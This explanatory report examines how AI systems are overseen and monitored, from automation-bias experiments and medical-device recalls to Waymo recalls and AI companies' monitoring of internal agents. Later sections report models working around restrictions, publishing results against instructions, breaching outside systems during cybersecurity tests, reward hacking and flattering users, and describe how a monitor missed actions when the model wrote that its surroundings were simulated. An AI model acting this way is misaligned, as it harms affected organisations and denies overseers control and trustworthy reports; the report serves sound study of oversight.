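Wrong AI advice can still mislead people who have been trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did so, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

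The Washington experiment tested something closer to the bias training that many employers already use. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a racial group with high or low status, before screening candidates, and others took it afterwards. Taking the test first increased selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by about 13%. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but none of the comparisons between individual conditions was significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The result is promising enough to try to replicate, but it does not yet justify employers relying on such training.

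Another approach is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. In the knee trial, clinicians did worse with the AI than without it on scans where its output fell in a certain middle range. The researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis in these cases would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. They based this estimate on the clinicians' combined answers from the two rounds and did not test the approach on anyone. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), a computer simulation, suggests that withholding advice helps when the person is better than the AI, and that showing everything is preferable when the AI is better.

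Feedback is hard to provide in hiring because the employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The professionals the JRC interviewed complained that they could not tell whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well.

Planted errors can supply some of that feedback. An employer could use the method of these experiments as a routine check, adding invented applications with deliberately wrong scores to the recruiter's normal work and counting how many the recruiter corrects. With one planted error a week, the employer would have about 50 results after a year. If the recruiter caught 35 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. If the recruiter caught all of the first 20, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. These figures cover only the kinds of error the employer thought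 to plant, and recruiters who can recognise an invented application will look more careful than they are.

### Yearly auditors are reviewers too

The participants in these experiments were not auditors, but auditors do similar work when they read files and judge somebody else's conclusions. The Greek teachers did not fully correct the scores they were shown, even when they believed a colleague had given them. An auditor who starts from the provider's own assessment or last year's report may also stay too close to it. It would be sensible for auditors to rate a sample of applications before they see the tool's scores. The evidence that this improves judgement is mixed, but rating a sample of 100 adds little work.

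Unlike the recruiter, the auditor can see many decisions together. Anyone who tallied 50 choices made with the severely biased tool in the Washington experiment would have noticed the bias, but an auditor who only reads individual files loses this advantage.

The interviews also suggest that auditors who depend on the company may put its interests first. The experiment that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more independent of the factories is better evidence on this point, because it tested auditors at work. An authority could also check AI auditors by having a second auditor repeat part of the work, or by including records with a known disparity in the data they audit.

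Override rates and interviews are weak evidence about the recruiter's oversight unless the auditor also knows which recommendations were wrong. The JRC's professionals often overruled the tool and still passed on its bias, and the knee clinicians sincerely denied having been misled.

### From short tasks to months of work

It is uncertain how far these results apply to everyday work. The Greek teachers scored one exercise, the participants in Washington screened candidates four times, and no real applicant lost a job. The JRC's professionals earned about four to six euros from their choices, while the teachers' only reward was a donation of 50 cents to charity. Recruiters may take more care at work because their reputations are at stake, but they may also have 200 approvals to finish in an afternoon. Goulas and colleagues expect that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could either increase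 reliance on AI or prompt more independent judgement.

Errors were also far more common than they would be with a good tool. The proposed score was wrong for every Greek teacher, and the advice was wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. If a hiring tool gets one application in a hundred wrong, a recruiter who handles 5,000 a year will encounter about one error a week. That recruiter has fewer chances to be misled, but also less practice in spotting errors and less reason to look for them.

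Months of use can change people in ways that a short experiment cannot capture. Recruiters may learn where a tool is weak, which would make them better overseers than the participants in these studies. They may also lose the skill they need to check it. Medical Economics reports signs of such a loss among doctors who had become used to AI assistance during colonoscopies.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that an employer cannot assume its recruiters will catch a tool's errors, but they do not show how many errors a particular recruiter will miss. To find out, the employer would have to test its own recruiters, and test them again after they have used the tool for several months.

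## Monitoring records from systems in use

Experiments with overseers last minutes or weeks, but hospitals have used AI for years and driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles. There are therefore records of what went wrong outside the laboratory. More recently, AI companies have begun to monitor the agents that write code for their own staff. In all three fields, observation has revealed faults that earlier tests missed, and people have often acted on them. Estimating how much harm a system does is much harder, because a harmful event is recorded only if somebody notices it.

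### Recalls and injury reports in medicine

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI medical devices, such as software that marks suspected strokes on scans. It collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers can recall devices that turn out to be faulty.

Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%) of the 903 AI devices covered by *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The median recall came 1.2 years after authorisation, and a quarter came after more than 2.9 years. These figures do not show how long it took to discover a fault, because some of the time may have passed before any hospital used the device, and some between the first complaint and the recall.

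The other 95% are not necessarily sound, because a device without a recall may have few users or a fault that nobody has reported. Recall figures therefore cannot show what share of devices, or of the hospitals using them, anyone monitors.

Injury reports have a similar gap. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of how AI errors reach patients, cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. To turn these shares of reports into a risk to patients, a researcher would need to know how many patients the devices had served and how many harmful events went unreported. The review found no estimate of AI-related harm that has such a denominator. Near misses usually outnumber injuries, so a collection with four times as many reports of harm as of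 near misses is probably missing most of the near misses.

MAUDE was also built for devices in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted MAUDE reports by a standard list of 27 kinds of device problem, one of which is specific to software. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* considers it unclear how well the database captures the problems of AI devices. If a program misses more tumours in one group of patients than in others, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis, and a doctor who also missed it has no reason to file a report.

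Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a trial on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched every cleared AI device to the recall records of November 2024. *PROACTIVE-AI*, which used the same data to predict recalls, found that devices with no reported clinical validation had significantly more recalls each, and larger ones. Publicly traded manufacturers also had more recalls, perhaps because more people use their products and notice the faults. The association between missing validation and recalls does not prove that trials would have prevented them, but it suggests that when a manufacturer does not validate a device before release, hospitals and patients find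 some of the faults instead.

A device that never malfunctions may still not help patients, and injury reports would not reveal this. Of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA, only three had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known case of outsiders checking a medical AI system in use involves a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its software, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a patient's risk from the hospital's records and updates the score during the stay.

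The first version applied the same fixed formula everywhere. Researchers outside the company then tested it on their own hospitals' patients. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the results ranged across studies from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, a strong result. A hospital therefore could not have predicted the model's performance on its own patients from any single figure measured before release.

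Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is a different type of model and learns from local data. A later study of 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The lowest of these is about equal to the highest AUC found for the old version, but the two ranges come from different hospitals and studies, so the gap between them does not measure the improvement exactly.

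The second version still produces many false alarms, and its performance varies considerably between hospitals. The study therefore recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients and find ways to silence needless alerts. It also notes that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without validating them locally. Much of what is known about the first version comes from researchers who chose to study it, and a hospital without such researchers could have used it for years without learning how well it worked.

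Hospital records can also mislead the people who do check. Many studies judge the model by a single score for each patient, such as the highest during the stay. If that score came after doctors had started treatment, the study counts a success, even though the alarm gave doctors no new information. A useful warning can also be recorded as a false alarm if it leads a doctor to treat an infection before it turns into sepsis.

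### From crash counts to crash rates

Cars are easier to observe than diagnoses, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has unusually detailed records. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%.

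A raw count of crashes would not support any such comparison. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why data that companies collect for a regulator can be accurate and still be a poor basis for ranking systems. A fleet that drives more has more opportunities to crash, so the count must be adjusted for *exposure*, such as miles driven. The comparison group has to drive under similar conditions, and both groups have to record the same kinds of event. Those events must also reflect the ability being compared. Whoever supplies the data may also have an interest in the result.

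A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, shows why exposure data is needed. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined the crash reports that companies sent to the federal road-safety regulator between 2021 and 2024. It counted 89 crashes of Waymo vehicles that a person would probably have reported to the police, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Outsiders can't tell whether Zoox was the safest or the most dangerous of the three, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage.

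The researchers also had to discard most of the reports to make a fair comparison with human drivers. People leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, while the companies had to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, the researchers had 736 crashes and judged that a person would have reported only 22% of them. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

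Waymo deals with unreported crashes differently, by raising the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74% instead of 82%, which still supports the same conclusion. Location matters more, because Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. An analyst who compared taxis in one city with drivers in the other could make the same fleet look excellent or mediocre.

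The institute's result supports Waymo's claim well because its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, though they still had to rely on mileage the company supplied. IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but that the current data system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

Software updates also make the driving record harder to interpret. Bryan Reimer of MIT, quoted in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), points out that today's software may differ from the software that drove many of the recorded miles. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's benchmark. By the rule of three, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash before anyone could rule out, with 95% confidence,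 that it was as dangerous as a human driver. The fleet's 271 million recorded miles are therefore strong evidence about its past safety, but weaker evidence about the safety of a recent update.

### Eleven incidents without a crash

Despite these figures, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on 5 November, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused it nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's recall documents list eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, and none of the cars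 hit anything.

The ban and the 82% reduction are compatible. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, so the comparison gives no reason to think the cars are safe there. Even if freeways had been included, the eleven incidents would not have counted as crashes, because none was a collision. A car that drives among road workers without hitting them has the same crash record as one that keeps away from them. The department acted on near misses, which reveal this kind of danger earlier than injuries do.

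Finding the problem was quicker than fixing it. Similar incidents in May 2026 had already led to a restriction, corrective measures and a first nationwide pause. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because they might enter construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

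Waymo then issued two more recalls in November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned how the cars respond to police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo completed that update on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Until it has one, Waymo is keeping passengers off freeways and testing there with specialists behind the wheel. California will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that the cars can detect construction zones and respond safely. Observing the cars in use has thus led to a new pre-release test for a service that had already carried passengers.

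### A fault near school buses

The dates in another recall let readers trace a fault from its introduction. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The company described what happened in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

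| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do |
| Mid-September | The software is in broad use |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's own field monitoring picks up |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
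| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo decides on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles |

The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. A long-standing feature kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it and make the car move off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had not caused this before the update. A tester who had approved the feature a year earlier would have had no reason to doubt that result.

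Waymo found the cause within about five weeks of the first known case because it had noticed such cases becoming more frequent. A single car passing a bus might have looked like an isolated mistake. This is a strong example of monitoring, with a named committee that could order a fix.

Outsiders also monitored the cars. Michigan Public (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a car driving around a school bus in September, and that NHTSA opened its investigation in October in response to a media report. The school district in Austin, Texas, separately documented 19 violations. Waymo's chronology lists 12 police citations and no collisions.

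The fix may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether it was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not reached a finding, and the later incidents may have a different cause. Without records from after the update, nobody would have had a reason to re-examine the fix.

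### Monitoring agents inside AI companies

AI companies give agents access to their code and research, and some worry that a misaligned agent could abuse this access. They therefore use *offline* monitoring, which takes place after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how it works. A separate AI model reads transcripts of what agents did and flags suspicious activity. People then examine the flagged cases, judge whether they are worrying and decide what to do.

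OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic in this way and sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read the whole conversation, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. It found that agents were sometimes too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming.

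The 99.9% is the share of traffic the monitor covers, not the share of harmful actions it detects. If the monitor detected 80% of the harmful actions in the traffic it read, it would catch about 80% of all harmful actions, and extending it to the last 0.1% of traffic would hardly change that. The missing traffic comes mainly from unusual or local set-ups, so it is not a random sample. The 30-minute figure applies only to cases the monitor has detected and rated as serious, so it does not show how long misbehaviour lasts.

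As a check on detection, OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with other behaviour they had not reported. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because employees tend to report conspicuous misbehaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to recognise. The company runs several monitors, including older models, over the same transcripts, which reduces the risk that they all miss the same misbehaviour.

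Outsiders have begun to test such claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) on measuring how well monitors perform. It aims to work out how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs. An evaluator has also spent a month inside Anthropic stress-testing the company's monitoring of internal agents. To audit a monitor, an auditor needs transcripts in which the harmful actions are already known, and can then count how many of them the monitor flags and how many harmless actions it flags by mistake.

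*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found in pre-release tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Who holds the data and who can stop the system

The three fields differ in who can see a problem and who can do something about it.

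| | Medical devices | Waymo's taxis | Agents inside AI companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the data | Hospitals and manufacturers; the FDA receives reports | Waymo; regulators receive crash reports, and the public can see the cars | The developer |
| Who can stop the system | The hospital, or the manufacturer through a recall | Waymo, or California by restricting its permit | The developer |
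| Known delay | Median of 1.2 years from authorisation to recall | About five weeks at most from the first known school-bus case to its cause | Up to 30 minutes from a serious flag to a human reviewer |

The delays measure different stages, so they do not prove that AI companies find faults faster than hospitals. But some of the difference is real, because Waymo owns all its cars, collects their data in one place and can update them within two weeks. A manufacturer of medical software may have to learn about a fault from hospitals that use different versions and keep separate records. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates, so reports about the same product may describe different versions of it.

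An AI company can stop its own agent at once, but that does not make it accountable, because outsiders mostly have to take its word for what the agent did. Waymo has an equally strong interest in its own record, but its cars drive on public roads, where a school district could count violations and a television station could broadcast one. The public cannot observe an agent running in a data centre this way. Access for independent evaluators matters more for such systems, because it is the main way to check what the operator reports.

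California's power over Waymo's permit also made observation more effective. The regulator did not have to prove that the cars were worse than human drivers, or wait for an injury, before restricting them. New York City's department had much less basis for acting under the city's law on hiring tools, which sets no minimum impact ratio.

### Harms that nobody logged

All these records depend on someone or something noticing the event. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, say in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough alone for monitoring generative AI in health care. They want developers to track drift and hospitals to watch how the tools affect safety in daily work. They also warn that data kept inside separate organisations may limit such monitoring. For example,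 if an AI tool wrongly reassures a patient who later goes to a different hospital, the first hospital may never learn of the mistake.

Comparing two separate records of the same events can give a rough estimate of how many events are missing from both. Suppose that in one month a hospital's software logs 40 errors by an AI tool, nurses record 30, and 12 errors appear in both lists. The software logged 12 of the 30 errors the nurses recorded, or 40%. If it logged the same share of all errors, its 40 entries imply a total of about 100. The two lists contain 58 different errors between them, so about 42 went unrecorded.

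The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If nurses and software both catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. The same problem affects OpenAI's comparison with its employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every case employees reported, but this would imply that it misses almost nothing only if employees were as likely to notice hidden misbehaviour as obvious misbehaviour.

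The alternative is to examine cases that raised no alarm. A hospital could have specialists reread a random sample of scans that both the AI and the doctor had cleared. This finds errors that nobody complained about, if the specialists can recognise them. It works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. If the specialists find no errors in 300 scans, the error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

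## Cases in which a check failed or worked

Detailed accounts of single cases can show who knew about a fault and what they could do about it, which error rates and crash rates do not. But these accounts come from parties with an interest in how people judge the case. In three of the four cases here, the main account comes from the company responsible.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

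OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests covered the model's personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also with sensitive subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge its behavior. A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

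OpenAI's update did well in automated tests and trial users liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The problem was sycophancy, which the testers did not identify. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discourage it. The company decided to trust the trial users.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Three days later, OpenAI disclosed the testers' doubts in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and called the release the wrong decision. The second account also helps explain why the user trial gave no warning. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guide training, and the trial counted the same kind of rating, so a model trained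 to please users would tend to do well in it.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI staff watched early usage and complaints over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Only OpenAI could make these changes, though users could complain or instruct the model to answer differently.

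OpenAI withdrew the model in five days, which is quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on the new one's bad encouragement.

One check before release did find a possible problem, but OpenAI overruled it, so better use of the existing checks might have prevented the release. The case does not show that a company should stop a release whenever a tester feels uneasy, because outsiders do not know how often OpenAI's testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over such behaviour even when the only evidence is a tester's impression.

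### Dutch parents and an unexplained score

The Dutch tax authorities adopted a risk model in 2013 to select childcare benefit applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authorities did not assess the model's effects on human rights before using it. The model used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores. It also changed its own workings as it learned from experience.

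Officials investigated the applications that the model selected, but they could not see which facts had produced a score. A high score gave them a reason to look for mistakes, but they could not tell whether the applicant's nationality had contributed to it.

Officials could ask parents for more evidence, but the authorities consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing, so parents could not easily clear up a misunderstanding. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of detecting fraud, which gave them an incentive to find it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the officials lacked access to the relevant facts and worked under incentives that discouraged fitting intentions. Blaming them alone would make them a moral crumple zone.

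Better information would not have solved everything, because the rules made parents repay large sums at once over a missing signature or a late contribution. An official who understood a file perfectly might still have ruined a family by applying them. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

The results of such investigations can also seem to confirm the model's risk scores. Suppose that 10% of Dutch applicants and 10% of foreign applicants make a minor mistake, and that officials check 5% of the Dutch files and 20% of the foreign ones. Among 1,000 applicants in each group, they will find about five mistakes by Dutch applicants and 20 by foreign ones. A model trained on these totals, without correcting for the different rates of checking, will give foreigners even higher risk scores. Checking some files at random would guard against this.

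Parents, lawyers, journalists, whistle-blowers and the National Ombudsman all raised the alarm, but only the authorities could switch the model off. The scandal reached the public in 2018. The benefits office stopped using the model in November 2019, but only because it needed the staff to deal with objections and complaints. It abandoned the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with data protection law. That same month, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its investigation into the use of applicants' nationality. The office did not approve its assessment of the model's privacy risks until March 2021, eight months after abandoning the model. By then the authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and the cabinet had fallen.

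The model was in use for about six years, and officials reviewed the cases it selected. Nobody can tell from this how well they would have done with a full explanation of each score. Simply reading the list of inputs before the model was used would have helped, because the list included a question about citizenship. But the reader would also have needed the power to remove the question, since the authorities had chosen to include it.

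### A model that OpenAI suspended

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended its staff's access to an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing tests had not caught the behaviour that led to the suspension. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that tests designed for models that work on shorter tasks can miss such problems.

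When this model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and reported back. Each of its steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something its users would not have approved. Kaptein and colleagues describe this problem for agents in general. In one case, the model published results outside the company against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work.

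OpenAI had given access to only a limited group and was monitoring them, so it could suspend the model without disrupting any customers. It used the failures to build new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has examined it. OpenAI then restored limited access, which had been back for several weeks by 20 July. It does not say when it suspended the model, so outsiders cannot work out how long the misbehaviour went on before then.

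To test the new monitor, OpenAI replayed tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor, but it gave no figures. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so the replay is weak evidence about how they would handle a new kind.

The case supports releasing a model in stages, as Sharkey and colleagues recommend, because a small, monitored group encountered the problem before the public could. OpenAI also found that improving the model on tests derived from the incidents made it safer in use, so the case does not count against testing before release.

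The day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. During a cybersecurity test, its models had left an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach.

### Tests that reached outside systems

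OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three incidents. It found a fourth in August. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, so Anthropic runs them with some safeguards switched off. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open.

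Nobody had adequately checked that the environment was sealed. Anthropic had audited the models' behaviour before release, but acknowledged in a longer assessment in September that the audit gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The audit had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real. METR had also examined Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, before release. METR (2026) describes this as a preliminary evaluation that tested the model's abilities on 38 difficult software tasks. A good result on those tasks was not evidence that the model would respect the limits of a cybersecurity exercise.

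The records show how long the incidents remained undetected.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January | The earliest incident takes place |
| April | The earliest of the other three takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its own incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its search and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the three organisations affected |
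| August | It finds the January incident in records that the first search had missed |

The runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic or its partner could have stopped them, but neither was watching closely enough. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company already monitored its internal coding agents, but generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only afterwards. The largest gap in monitoring was in tests run by outside partners.

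AISI discovered a similar incident in its own tests much sooner. It had deliberately given the models internet access, and some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a general security alert on the 28th prompted staff to examine the agents' activity, and they ended all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledged that monitoring designed for the test could have detected the behaviour earlier. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project, and one of the project's maintainers refused it. Human review worked here because the maintainer could examine the proposed change itself, and it would not take effect without the maintainer's approval.

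Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. A system that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents would have stopped two. The safeguards on its public models would have blocked all three, but they flag so much activity that Anthropic does not use them in cybersecurity tests. A third monitor, which reads records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

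The problem may extend beyond one company's monitor. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating real people as simulated, and that models from other providers produced similar results. They warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. The belief that nothing was real seems to have made harmful behaviour more likely here, whereas some models behave better when they recognise a test.

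Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The version it chose did slightly worse in tests of its behaviour, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to leave out some of the training the other version had received. As with GPT-4o, the developer gave more weight to evidence that people liked the product than to a weak warning before release.

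The incidents took place under unusual conditions, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything and its safeguards are on. But they are strong evidence that a test before release can itself do harm and needs to be monitored while it runs. Anthropic now blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, and asks its partners to check before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to records and staff.

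### Models changed before release

Checks have also changed models before release. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing the assigned task. For example, the model had learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier point and changed the tasks that had taught these habits.

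Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, an unreleased model at a later stage of development. The pause may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI said it would still release the model eventually.

Nobody knows what either model would have done without these interventions, but Anthropic has tested what can happen when a developer leaves faulty training tasks in place. It trained a version of its Claude Opus 4.8 model on 80 sets of tasks that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other models never did. This is good evidence that removing such tasks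 can prevent serious misbehaviour, although every attack took place in a simulation.

Anthropic found that human reviewers screening its training tasks had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training longer than necessary.

### How cases come to light

A company that stops a bad release has little reason to publish what happened. Failures are harder to keep secret, especially when they affect users or other organisations. Published cases therefore probably make checks before release look less effective than they are.

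They can also make observation in use look better than it is. If the tests and the monitoring both miss a fault, there is no case to report. The January incident might have remained unknown if Anthropic had not gone back through its records. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 also came partly from more searching, because OpenAI's report led Anthropic to investigate. The cluster is therefore poor evidence that such incidents had suddenly become more common.

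Even investigations that count every run give very different rates:

- Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500.
- AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of these, out of the 43 runs that used it, or about one in five.
- In Anthropic's simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

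The first figure covers many models and tests. AISI gave its agents open internet access and, in some runs, accidentally led them to believe the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic's simulation used software to try to provoke misbehaviour. None of these rates shows how often Mythos 5 would behave this way for ordinary customers.
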